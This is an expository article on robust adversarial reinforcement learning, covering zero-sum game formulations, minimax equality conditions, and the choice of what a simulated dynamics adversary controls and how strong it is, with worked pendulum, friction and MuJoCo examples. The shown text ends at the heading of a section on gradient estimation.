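# Training robust agents against an adversary that perturbs dynamics: the zero-sum game and its gradient methods

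## The two-player game and what counts as solving it

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains controllers, mostly for robots, to keep working when the physics differs from what they trained on. Two programs learn side by side in a simulator. The agent learns a task such as walking, and the adversary learns to disturb the simulated physics so that the agent does badly. The reasoning is that an agent that copes with a skilled adversary should also cope with ordinary inaccuracies in the simulator.

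*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which gave the RARL method its name, describes a simulated two-legged walker that learns on carpet and then has to walk on ice. Engineers train in simulators because practice on real hardware is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, but no simulator gets friction and masses exactly right. A walker whose gait relies on more grip than the floor provides will fall.

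At every time step, the simulator is in a state s, which for this walker is a list of 17 numbers, including joint angles and velocities. The agent chooses an action a (the torques its motors apply) and receives a reward r, which is higher when the walk is going well. The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state s′ and depend on friction and mass. The agent's policy π_θ(a | s) is a neural network with weights θ that turns a state into a probability distribution over actions. The return of a run is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts θ to raise the expected return J(θ).

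Most methods do this by following a gradient. The basic estimator, REINFORCE, dates from 1992, and Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, write it down for both players of a game. For a single agent it rests on the identity

∇θ J(θ) = E[ R · Σₜ ∇θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where R is the return of the run. The agent tries things, and the update makes the actions in high-return runs more probable. The dynamics do not appear in the formula, because they do not depend on θ. That is convenient, since the agent can learn from runs without knowing any physics. It is also the weakness: runs from a simulator with the wrong friction give the right gradient for the wrong robot.

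One obvious fix is to vary the friction during training and maximise the average return. Pinto and colleagues object that nobody can list every parameter that might differ between the simulator and the world, and that a policy with a good average return can still fail in a large share of environments. They aim instead to improve the worst few per cent of cases. Random sampling finds those cases slowly, so they use a second learner to search for them.

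### Modelling errors as an opponent's moves

The idea of treating model error as an adversary comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory about keeping machines stable when their models are inaccurate. Morimoto and Doya brought it into reinforcement learning with *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, published as a conference paper in 2000 and then as the 2005 journal article that later work usually cites.

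Their test case was a pendulum that a motor has to swing up and balance, and it is small enough to check the idea by hand. Write φ for the angle from upright, τ for the motor's torque, m for the weight, μ for the friction and l for the length, which is 1 metre. The physics is

m l² φ̈ = −μ φ̇ + m g l sin φ + τ.

The controller trained with m = 1 kg and μ = 0.01, and then faced a pendulum with m = 3 kg and μ = 0.3. Suppose one insists on describing the second pendulum with the equation of the first plus an extra torque w. A line of algebra gives

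w = −(2/3) τ − 0.09 φ̇.

So the heavier, stickier pendulum behaves exactly like the training pendulum with something pushing back on it, and most of that push cancels two thirds of the motor's torque. The push depends on the speed and on the agent's own action, and it works against the motor at every step, unlike random noise. Morimoto and Doya note more generally that disturbances from modelling errors can be strongly correlated, so the usual assumption of Gaussian noise may fail.

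H-infinity control therefore prepares for the worst possible w instead of guessing its form. The engineer designs the controller so that the loop amplifies disturbances into errors by at most some factor c. By the small gain theorem, the loop then stays stable for every stable modelling error whose own amplification, from error back to disturbance, is below 1/c. Finding such a controller amounts to solving a game in which one side picks the control and the other picks w. In Morimoto and Doya's version, the agent's reward at each moment is r + c²|w|². The opponent tries to lower the total, so the second term penalizes it for large disturbances. If c is too low, this penalty is too weak and the game has no solution.

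They trained an actor, a "disturber" and a critic that estimates future reward, all at once. Near the upright position, where the physics is almost linear, the learned policies came close to the closed-form solution from H-infinity theory. On the full swing-up task, the robust controller succeeded with both pendulums, while a standard one succeeded only with the pendulum it had trained on, though in fewer swings. The test used one simulated pendulum with one changed setting, so the result is more an illustration of the idea than strong evidence for it.

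### The game

Pinto and colleagues kept the opponent, swapped the price on disturbances for a cap on the adversary's force, and used neural networks for both players. The formal object underneath is a zero-sum Markov game. In each state s, both players see s and act at the same moment. The agent draws a from π_θ(· | s), and the adversary draws b from its own policy ν_ω(· | s), a network with weights ω. The next state comes from dynamics that now depend on both actions, P(s′ | s, a, b). The agent receives r(s, a, b) and the adversary receives −r(s, a, b). With the notation of Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, a single function describes the whole contest:

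J(θ, ω) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ].

The agent chooses θ to make J large, and the adversary chooses ω to make it small.

When the adversary's policy ν_ω is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary one-player problem. Averaging over the adversary's actions gives its dynamics, Σ_b ν_ω(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b), and the best policy for those dynamics is the agent's best response to ω. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves that this reduction is exact, and adds that its premise of a fixed adversary fails in every run where both players learn at once. Each change in ω changes the problem the agent is solving.

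The number that matters for robustness is the agent's worst-case return, min over ω of J(θ, ω): what θ still earns when the adversary plays its best response. A saddle point is a pair (θ*, ω*) from which neither player gains by changing alone,

J(θ, ω*) ≤ J(θ*, ω*) ≤ J(θ*, ω) for all θ and ω.

In a zero-sum game this is the same as a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is pure if each player settles on one parameter vector. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over parameter vectors. The player draws one θ from it and keeps that θ for the whole run, whereas a random policy π_θ makes a new random choice at every time step.

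Gradient methods work with the game gradient field

F(θ, ω) = (−∇θ J, ∇ω J).

Let z = (θ, ω) and let η be a small step size. The update z − ηF(z) then performs gradient ascent on J for the agent and gradient descent on J for the adversary. Sign conventions differ across this literature, which causes confusion. Optimisation papers usually write the problem as min over x of max over y of f(x, y). Setting x = θ, y = ω and f = −J turns that problem into this one and gives the same vector F.

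### Who moves first

In the max-min problem, max over θ of min over ω of J, the agent chooses θ first and the adversary responds knowing θ. In the min-max problem, the adversary chooses ω first and the agent responds knowing ω. Moving second never hurts, so the max-min value is at most the min-max value. The two are equal if a saddle point exists, but without one they can differ, even in a game with a single time step.

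Suppose the agent picks θ and the adversary picks ω, both from [−1, 1], and let J = (θ − ω)². The agent tries to maximize this squared distance, and the adversary tries to minimize it.

If the agent commits first to a fixed θ, the adversary answers ω = θ and the return is 0, so max-min is 0. If the adversary commits first, the agent picks the end of the interval further from ω and gets a return of (1 + |ω|)². The adversary minimizes this by choosing ω = 0, so min-max is 1. Since the two values differ, the game has no pure saddle point.

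Now let the agent toss a coin and play −1 or 1 with equal chance. Its expected return against any ω is

½(−1 − ω)² + ½(1 − ω)² = 1 + ω²,

which is never below 1. The adversary, for its part, can hold the agent to 1 by playing 0. The coin toss together with ω = 0 is a mixed equilibrium with value 1. The gain from randomising has a tidy explanation. For any distribution over θ, the adversary's best reply is the mean, and what remains is the variance. A fixed choice has variance 0. The coin toss has the largest variance the interval allows.

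That guarantee holds only on average. If ω is 1, the agent earns 4 on half its draws and 0 on the other half, and for a robot, earning 0 may mean falling.

The example also shows that a zero of F is only a candidate for a saddle point. Both components of F equal −2(θ − ω), so the field vanishes all along the line θ = ω, and gradient steps stop there. The agent earns 0 on that line and would do better almost anywhere else. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) uses sin(x + y) for a similar purpose. Wherever its gradient vanishes, the function curves the same way in both variables, so one of the two players is at its own worst point. That game therefore has no pure equilibrium, not even a local one.

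### When the two values agree

The classical good news is Shapley's theorem of 1953. If the game has finitely many states and actions, γ is below 1 and the players may use random policies, then max-min equals min-max, and both players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state. The proof builds the value V(s) of each state from the equation

V(s) = max over the agent's action probabilities, min over the adversary's, of E[ r + γV(s′) ].

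In each state, the right-hand side is a small matrix game, so the order of the maximum and minimum does not matter as long as both players may randomise (von Neumann's minimax theorem). Applying the right-hand side to two different guesses for V multiplies the distance between them by at most γ, so repeating this makes every guess converge to the same answer.

Garrido-Merchán works a two-state case by hand. The game alternates between the states whatever the players do, and γ is 0.9. In state 0 the players match pennies for a stake of 1, which is worth 0 to either side under random play. In state 1 the agent picks a row and the adversary a column of

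| | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 0 | 3 |
| row 2 | 2 | −1 |

and random play is worth 1 to the agent. Hence V(0) = 0.9 V(1) and V(1) = 1 + 0.9 V(0), which gives V(0) ≈ 4.74 and V(1) ≈ 5.26. Take the agent's randomness away and the picture changes a lot. An opponent who knows the agent's choice wins every round of pennies and holds it to 0 in the other state, so the agent can guarantee only about −5.26 from state 0.

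Whether the agent needs randomness depends on what the adversary sees. According to Garrido-Merchán, a deterministic policy is good enough if the adversary observes the agent's action before choosing the dynamics, because randomness then hides nothing from it. If the adversary must commit before it sees the action, the best robust policy is in general random. When the adversary is a learned network, which case applies depends on whether the network takes the agent's action as an input, which it does not in RARL.

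RARL is also not a finite game, because its states and actions are continuous and its policies are neural networks. Pinto and colleagues nevertheless write min-max = max-min for it and cite two sources. The first is *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2015), in which Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues assume finite action sets and say in a footnote that continuous state spaces are beyond their scope. The second is a 1997 work by Patek on stochastic shortest path games. A journal article on the same class of games, *Stochastic shortest path games* (1999), allows a continuum of actions but only finitely many states. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues repeat the equality for continuous games in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), while *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency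 Regularization* (2026) limits the guarantee to finite state and action spaces.

Continuity is probably the smaller problem. Shapley's theorem has been extended to compact action sets (closed and bounded, such as torques between two limits), and *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) relies on an extension from 1970 that holds "under proper conditions". So the equality in the RARL paper may well be true if both players can choose any random policy.

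The larger problem is that training searches only the policies that one network can represent, rather than all random policies, and the theorems do not cover that smaller set. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) explain why in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*. The usual minimax theorems need a payoff that is concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's. They also need convex sets of choices, so that a blend of two allowed choices is also allowed. If the choices are network weights, the payoff condition fails because J has hills and valleys as a function of θ. Treating the functions that the networks compute as the choices can fix this, but then the sets are not convex, because a blend of two functions that the network can compute need not be a function it can compute.

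Many continuous-control policies draw their action from a bell curve centred on the network's output. In the one-step game, if such a policy has a small standard deviation σ, the adversary can limit its return to σ² by aiming at the centre. These policies cannot represent the two-spike distribution that earns 1.

This doesn't prove that the equality fails for any particular robot. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that J is not concave-convex even in finite games where the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, yet the equality still holds there by Shapley's theorem. For networks that face an adversary acting on the dynamics, the equality is an assumption that may hold in some tasks and fail in others.

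A few partial results are encouraging. Gidel and colleagues prove that for games whose payoff is linear in each player's mixed strategy, a single pair of sufficiently large networks can come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium between players of limited capacity. The larger network in effect imitates a small mixture of smaller ones. Their examples include StarCraft agents that receive an extra input at the start of a game and keep it throughout, which lets one network play a mixed strategy. Standard robot policies have no such input. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the minimax equality holds exactly for a class of neural-network policies, but its adversary changes the rewards, not the dynamics.

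Mixed strategies restore the equality more generally. If J is continuous and both parameter sets are closed and bounded, Glicksberg's 1952 theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium whatever J's shape, and capping the size of the weights is enough to bound the sets. Kamalaruban and colleagues recast robust training in this form because a pure equilibrium might not exist. This requires searching over probability distributions on weight space, and the space of such distributions is infinite-dimensional. Jin and colleagues show that a finite collection of policies, each drawn with equal chance, comes close enough to a mixed equilibrium, but the collection size in their bound grows with the number of the opponent's parameters. An adversary with two hidden layers of 64 units, as in RARL's walker, has more than five thousand parameters. The bound gives a sufficient size and may be far too pessimistic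 (two policies were enough in the one-step game), but a collection that large would be impractical to train.

### What a robust agent needs

Engineers look for a saddle point because they want a θ with a high worst-case return. The order of play is max-min: the engineer fixes θ before deploying the robot, which then encounters whatever friction the world has. Ice does not adapt to the walker's policy.

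At a saddle point (θ*, ω*), the agent has the best possible worst-case return. The worst-case return of θ* is J(θ*, ω*). For any other θ, the worst-case return is at most J(θ, ω*), which is at most J(θ*, ω*). *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) gives the corresponding result for an agent under attack from another player, and remarks that equilibrium is a stronger condition than robustness requires, because the attacker's policy must also be optimal.

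A θ with the best worst-case return need not be part of a saddle point. By Jin and colleagues' argument, such a θ exists whenever J is continuous and the parameter sets are closed and bounded, even if there is no saddle point. Its guarantee may be weak. In the one-step game, every fixed θ ties for best with a guarantee of 0. Finding such a θ is also NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known that works for every J. It is still the right target, and finding a saddle point is one way to reach it.

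The distinction affects how one measures progress. Theorists often score a pair of policies by its equilibrium gap, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses to define an approximate Nash equilibrium:

max over θ′ of J(θ′, ω) − min over ω′ of J(θ, ω′).

The gap is zero exactly at a saddle point. It adds the two players' shortcomings together, so a large gap may mean that the agent is fragile, or only that the current adversary is weak while the agent is as robust as it can be. Only the second term, which measures the agent's robustness, matters to the engineer. It is hard to compute because it requires the adversary's true best response, and training finds only an approximate one. A trained adversary may miss the agent's weak spot, so the agent's return against it is an upper bound on the worst-case return.

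The minimum also covers only what the adversary can do. In the pendulum example, tripling the weight and raising the friction had the effect of a disturbance of about two thirds of the motor's torque. An agent trained against an adversary limited to half the motor's torque could reach an exact saddle point of its game and still have no guarantee for the 3 kg pendulum.

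## Choosing what the adversary controls and how strong it is

The worst-case return is a minimum over everything the adversary may do, so the adversary's powers determine which errors the agent learns to withstand. The usual options are to let the adversary apply forces to the agent's body, interfere with the agent's commands, set physical constants such as mass, or choose the transition probabilities directly. Each option also needs a limit on the size of the perturbation, and a badly chosen limit can make training useless.

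### Pushing the body

In RARL the adversary applies forces. If q lists the positions of the body's joints, the simulator solves an equation of the form

M(q) q̈ = (motor, gravity and contact forces) + Σₖ Bₖ(q) wₖ, with |wₖ| ≤ W.

M(q) describes the body's inertia, wₖ is the adversary's force at point k, and Bₖ(q) converts that force into its effect on each joint. The engineer chooses the points. Pinto and colleagues used standard test bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Their adversary pushes both feet of the two-legged Walker2d, the foot of the one-legged Hopper, the torso and both feet of the HalfCheetah runner, and the middle of a pole balanced on a cart. These bodies move in a vertical plane, so each push has two components, and Walker2d's adversary outputs four numbers at every step.

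An adversary that pushes on the robot can imitate a change in friction. Suppose a foot presses on the floor with 100 N, and the friction coefficient is 1.0 in training but 0.4 on the real floor. The training floor holds the foot against sideways loads of up to 100 N, and the real floor only up to 40 N. In the simplest model of friction, the adversary can imitate the real floor exactly by pushing the foot with 60 N in the direction it is about to slide. The foot then slips once the robot's own sideways load passes 40 N, and while it slides, the floor's 100 N of friction minus the 60 N push leaves a drag of 40 N. But the push has to change with the state. It must turn when the load turns, grow with the weight on the foot, and vanish when the foot leaves the ground.

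Trained adversaries learn tricks of this kind. The Hopper adversary of Pinto and colleagues pushed horizontally against the robot's motion while it was in the air. When the foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed upward, which reduces friction by taking weight off the foot.

The imitation is usually imperfect. The weight on a foot depends partly on the agent's current torques, which RARL's adversary does not observe, so it can at best learn what the agent usually does in that state. A wrong torso mass is even harder to imitate, because an extra Δm kilograms act like a force Δm(g − ẍ) on the torso, where g is gravity and ẍ is the torso's acceleration, and pushes on the feet cannot in general reproduce that force. The RARL policies for Hopper and Walker2d still performed better than standard ones when the torso mass changed, so some of their robustness must come from something other than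 exact imitation.

### Interfering with the agent's commands

An adversary that applies forces needs access to the simulator's physics. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor avoid this in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* by letting the adversary act only through the agent's own motors. They define two variants of the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard one-player problem.

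In the noisy action robust MDP, or NR-MDP, the agent commands a, the adversary commands b, and the simulator executes the mixture

(1 − δ)a + δb.

With δ = 0.1 and actions between −1 and 1, an agent that commands 1 gets 0.9 + 0.1b, which lies between 0.8 and 1, so the adversary can weaken a full command by up to a fifth but can't strengthen it. An agent that commands 0 gets between −0.1 and 0.1.

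The pendulum from the previous section shows how much variation in mass a given δ covers. A pendulum of m kilograms responds to the motor like the 1 kg training pendulum with its torque divided by m. If the adversary always plays b = −a, the executed action is (1 − 2δ)a, so δ = 0.1 covers pendulums up to 25% heavier. Covering the 3 kg pendulum would require δ to be at least 1/3, and slightly more because of the extra friction. A lighter pendulum acts like one with a stronger motor, and the mixture can reproduce that only while the agent's commands are small.

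In the probabilistic action robust MDP, or PR-MDP, the simulator executes the agent's action a with probability 1 − δ and the adversary's action b with probability δ. At δ = 0.1, the average executed action still lies between 0.8 and 1 when the agent commands 1. But the simulator now executes the agent's exact command on nine steps out of ten, on average, and may execute −1 on the other steps. Tessler and colleagues compare this to a sudden shove, and NR-MDP to a steady force or a wrong mass. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) relates PR-MDP to another common way of limiting an adversary, by total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under two distributions. Giving the adversary control with probability δ changes the probability of any event at the next step by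 at most δ.

Both models are attractive because the engineer has to set only one number, but they leave out any disturbance that the motors cannot produce. For example, when a robot is in mid-air, its joint motors cannot change the path of its centre of mass, but a gust of wind can.

The two models differ in whether the agent needs randomness. For PR-MDP with finitely many states, Tessler and colleagues prove that the agent has an optimal policy that is deterministic, and that max-min equals min-max even when both players use only deterministic policies. This works because the value of a step splits into two parts,

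(1 − δ)[r(s, a) + γ E V(s′ | s, a)] + δ[r(s, b) + γ E V(s′ | s, b)].

The first part depends only on a and the second only on b, so the agent's best action is the same whatever the adversary does. The agent therefore gains nothing by being unpredictable.

This argument fails in NR-MDP because the two actions mix before they reach the physics. One counterexample has a single state, δ = 0.1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. If the agent plays 1, the adversary plays −1 and the reward is 0.8² = 0.64. If the agent instead picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, its average reward is 0.81 + 0.01b², which is at least 0.81 whatever action b the adversary picks. So a random policy can be strictly better, much as in the one-step game of the previous section.

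Tessler and colleagues built both models into DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which learns a deterministic policy and a network that estimates returns. They acknowledge that deterministic policies are not optimal for NR-MDP in general. On Hopper they tried δ at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. They trained five policies for each configuration and ran each for 100 episodes, without an adversary, on masses not used in training. PR-MDP did best with δ between 0.1 and 0.15. NR-MDP was often competitive but showed no clear pattern, and small changes in its settings could change the results radically.

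They then used δ = 0.1 on other MuJoCo tasks without further tuning. In most of them both models beat plain DDPG, even with no disturbance, which suggests that the adversary also acts as a regulariser. PR-MDP did worse than plain DDPG at balancing a pole on a cart. They suggest that either the settings tuned on Hopper don't suit this task, or an adversary with this much control stops the agent from solving it.

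Tessler and colleagues also let the agent act alone while collecting data and used the adversary only when computing updates, to separate the effect of encountering the adversary from the effect of planning for it. NR-MDP kept most of its gain, but PR-MDP needed the adversary during both data collection and updates.

### Setting masses and friction directly

If the engineer already knows which constants are uncertain, the adversary can simply choose them. Let ψ be a list of physical parameters and Ψ the set of allowed values. The problem becomes

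max over θ, min over ψ in Ψ, of J(θ, ψ),

with one ψ for the whole run. Every disturbance is then one that a real robot could meet, and the adversary has only a few numbers to choose. The cost is the one that Pinto and colleagues raised against randomising parameters: the list has to be right. An adversary that controls mass and friction does not prepare the agent for a delayed motor.

The adversary's parameter ranges should also include the standard values. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) lists a widely used set of ranges for MuJoCo. HalfCheetah's friction runs from 0.1 to 4.0 (standard value 0.4), and its torso mass from 0.1 to 7.0 (standard value 6.36). Hopper's torso mass runs from 0.1 to 3.0, which excludes the standard value of 3.53, so a policy that is optimal for the worst case in that range has no guarantee for the ordinary Hopper.

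### Choosing the transition probabilities

The most general adversary skips the physics and picks the transition probabilities themselves. In a robust Markov decision process, the engineer specifies an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible dynamics, and the agent solves

max over π, min over P in 𝒫, of J(π, P).

Forces, mixed actions and wrong masses all fit this form if 𝒫 contains the dynamics they can produce. But the minimum can be very hard to compute. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), without assumptions on 𝒫, even approximating the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard.

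The usual remedy is to assume that 𝒫 is rectangular. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the dynamics of each state from that state's own set, and its choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another:

𝒫 = 𝒫₁ × 𝒫₂ × … , with one factor for each state.

An sa-rectangular set goes further and has a separate factor for each pair of state and action. The worst-case value of a fixed policy then satisfies

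V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · min over p in 𝒫ₛₐ of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′) ].

The adversary now solves one small problem per state and action, without weighing the damage at one against the damage at another. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that, under s-rectangularity, one choice of dynamics is worst for a given policy from every starting state. Each application of the equation also shrinks errors by the factor γ, as in Shapley's proof, so simple iteration finds the answer. Without rectangularity, this contraction is lost. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the same point by likening the adversary's s-rectangular set to the agent's set of policies in an ordinary decision problem, since both allow a free choice in each state.

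The price is caution, because real errors usually affect many states together. Suppose a robot has to slide a crate across a floor and then climb a ramp made of the same material, and nobody knows whether the material is slippery or rough. The chances of success are

| | slippery | rough |
|---|---|---|
| slide the crate | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| climb the ramp | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With either material, the robot crosses both the floor and the ramp with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A rectangular adversary can make the floor rough and the ramp slippery, which lowers the probability to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the robot also has a detour that succeeds with probability 0.35, it would choose the detour based on the rectangular calculation, even though the original route is more likely to succeed with either material it could meet.

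Several weaker assumptions try to avoid this. In an r-rectangular set, which *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* also covers, the dynamics are a weighted sum of r shared components,

P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s′),

and the adversary chooses each component wᵢ separately. One component can influence many states, so their errors move together, and the worst case remains efficient to compute. A different approach gives the adversary a total budget. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the example of all dynamics whose overall distance from a reference model is at most some fixed amount. Damage in one state then uses up budget for the others, which is realistic but destroys rectangularity. The algorithms for these cases belong with the convergence proofs for policy gradients.

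### Why a free force is harsher than a wrong mass

An adversary whose policy can be any function of the state can choose its perturbation in each state independently. The forces in RARL therefore define an s-rectangular set of dynamics, except for any smoothness imposed by the adversary's network. Tessler and colleagues prove that PR-MDP is rectangular too. Training against these adversaries therefore produces the same caution as in the crate example.

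In the pendulum example, ignoring friction, the push that imitates the 3 kg version only weakens the motor. It is zero when the motor is off, so it never topples a balanced pendulum. To cover this error, a free adversary needs a cap of at least two thirds of the motor's maximum torque. With that cap, it can also push at full strength while the motor is idle, reverse direction at every step, or always push the way the pendulum is already falling. No fixed change in weight would produce these pushes, but the agent must prepare for them and may give up speed or reward to do so.

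One way to narrow the gap is to limit how quickly the disturbance changes. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) lets the physical parameters ψ drift during a run, but only by a bounded amount per step. It argues that rectangular sets produce very conservative policies because they allow the environment to change drastically from one step to the next.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, apply a similar limit to disturbances of the agent's actions and sensor readings. Their example is wind, which under the usual rules could blow hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next. If pₜ is the disturbance at step t, they require

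‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄.

They mostly set ε̄ to ε/5, so a full reversal takes ten steps. If ε̄ is at least 2ε, the second condition has no effect and the adversary is the ordinary one. The agent does not observe the previous disturbance, so the game is one of partial information.

Their training method, GRAD (Game-theoretic Response approach for Adversarial Defense), keeps a growing collection of policies for each player. It repeats four steps:

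1. Play the agent policies against the adversary policies and record the average returns in a table.
2. Solve the table as a matrix game, which gives each player a mixed strategy over its collection.
3. Train a new agent policy against adversaries drawn from their mixture, and a new adversary against agents drawn from theirs.
4. Add both new policies to the collections.

The output is a mixed strategy, which the previous section showed may be necessary. Liang and colleagues prove convergence to an approximate equilibrium for finite-length games with a fixed number of discrete actions, assuming each new policy is close to a best response. Their experiments use continuous actions, which the proof does not cover.

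The GRAD experiments covered five MuJoCo tasks, with fresh adversaries trained against each finished policy. On Humanoid, the hardest task, GRAD's return was 17% above the rival methods under ordinary action attacks and 40% above them under slowly changing ones. GRAD also did well when the robot's body changed. On Hopper with a stiffer leg joint, it scored 2692, against 2359 for the better of two variants of a robust actor-critic method. On HalfCheetah with a restricted back motor, it scored 1369 against 1143, though this was still far below the 6047 it scored without the restriction.

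It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the limit on change, because GRAD also uses collections of opponents and trained for 10 to 20 million steps, while some competing methods trained for 2 to 10 million. GRAD's training took 20 to 40 hours on a single V100 GPU.

In a side experiment, Liang and colleagues attacked the sensor readings of an existing robust method under different limits ε̄. The attack did the most harm at a small value, 0.02, and the agent's return rose as they loosened the limit. A looser limit only gives the adversary more options, so the agent's true worst-case return cannot rise. The adversaries with looser limits must therefore have missed stronger attacks that were available to them. Liang and colleagues suggest that the limit helps by narrowing the search. A restriction that makes disturbances more realistic can therefore also make the trained adversary stronger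 in practice.

### How the choices compare in practice

In the most direct recent comparison, *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained several kinds of adversary with the same networks and 20 random seeds each. One task was to balance a pole on a cart. For testing, they removed all adversaries and either applied a constant sideways force of 6 or changed the masses. In training, the force adversary could apply at most 2.5, and the two action models used δ = 0.1. The table gives average costs, so lower is better.

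| Training | No change | Force of 6 | Worst masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDPG | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random force | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Force adversary (RARL) | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| PR-MDP | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| NR-MDP | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |

Training on random masses helped when the mass was wrong, as expected when the training range covers the test range, but it did badly against a force. The force adversary made almost no difference. Both action adversaries made performance on the undisturbed task much worse and gave no clear benefit, which fits the failure Tessler and colleagues reported for PR-MDP on a similar task.

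Adversaries mattered more on a harder task, balancing a two-link pole, where the episode ends if the pole falls. RARL performed best of the existing methods under a constant force of 4, but random pushes worked better than its learned ones for forces up to 2 and for eight of nine combinations of masses. Lee and Lee did better than both at every force level by limiting their adversary's use of large forces that do little damage. An engineer who uses a learned adversary should therefore check that it beats random pushes, which take much less computation.

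Action adversaries have also had mixed results on larger bodies. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared TD3, a more stable successor of DDPG, with whichever of NR-MDP and PR-MDP did better in each test. Without disturbances, the action-robust policies scored 705 on the four-legged Ant, against 5548 for TD3, and 1461 on HalfCheetah, against 9745. Under the strongest attack, they scored 1070 on Walker2d, against 740 for TD3. The scores without disturbances conflict with the improvement that Tessler and colleagues saw on undisturbed tasks. Nie, Fu and colleagues were proposing a competing method and may have tuned these baselines less, but the original paper by Tessler and colleagues already showed that NR-MDP was sensitive to its settings.

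The alternative from Nie and colleagues has no adversary network. The executed action is a + b with every component of b between −ε and ε, and a second critic, which estimates returns under attack, learns from the target

r + γ · min over b of Q(s′, a′ + b).

A few gradient steps on b approximate the minimum. Training then updates the policy to increase a weighted average of its ordinary return and its return under attack. On Ant, this method scored 6228 without disturbances and 2853 under the strongest attack, where TD3 fell to 719. Including the ordinary return in the objective probably helps explain why the method kept its normal performance.

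### Choosing a strength

An agent learns almost nothing from a very weak adversary. With δ = 0.01, the NR-MDP adversary can reduce a full command only to 0.98, which corresponds to a pendulum about 2% too heavy. At zero strength, training is ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues write that very large forces skew the training data and make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from doing its task.

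We can calculate where that happens for the pendulum. Suppose the 1 kg version with a 1 metre arm has a motor that can exert up to 5 N·m. At an angle φ from upright, gravity exerts a torque of 9.8 sin φ N·m. Starting from rest, the motor can push the pendulum straight back up only if this torque is below 5 N·m, so the tilt must be less than about 31 degrees. An adversary capped at 2.5 N·m can reduce the agent's available torque to 2.5 N·m, which lowers the largest recoverable tilt to about 15 degrees. With a cap of 5 N·m, the adversary can cancel the motor completely, and no policy can recover from any tilt.

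The general version of this idea is the robust invariant set, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses to train safe policies. The set contains the states from which some policy can keep the system safe against every allowed disturbance. A stronger adversary shrinks it. If the task has to pass through states outside the set, no policy can guarantee safety, so the adversary is too strong and more training will not help. Computing the set exactly is impractical for bodies with many joints, such as walking robots, so engineers have to rely on rougher checks.

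A sensible starting point for the adversary's strength is the size of the errors that the robot is likely to meet. The friction example called for 60 N because the foot carried 100 N and the coefficient fell by 0.6. An unexpected 4 kg load calls for roughly 40 N where the robot carries it. *ADAPT* (2026), a method for walking humanoids, also used pushes of up to 40 N in training. Its policy receives a running estimate of the current disturbance, and an agent with such an estimate has less need to be cautious all the time. In tests of up to 60 N, this policy outperformed an otherwise identical one without the estimate at both 40 N and 60 N.

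The next step is to train at several strengths around that value and compare the policies on masses, frictions and pushes that were not in training. The return against the training adversary is a poor measure of robustness, since it falls as the adversary gets stronger even if the agent is becoming more robust. Nie and colleagues compared training strengths on Walker2d with test attacks of strength 0.2. Strengths between 0.20 and 0.25 worked best, with the lower end better against weak attacks and the higher end better against strong ones. For PR-MDP, the best range on Hopper was 0.1 to 0.15, but even 0.1 can be too much in pole balancing.

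The tests should include disturbances that differ in kind from the adversary's. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) tested a two-legged robot with both external pushes and noisy commands. Without adversarial training, the success rate fell to 12% at the highest level of command noise. With it, the robot also responded more evenly to pushes from different directions, which is some evidence that it had not merely learned to resist a single attack. If no fixed adversary strength gives both good normal performance and useful robustness, the engineer can start with a weak adversary and strengthen it during training.

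## Estimating both players' gradients and taking turns

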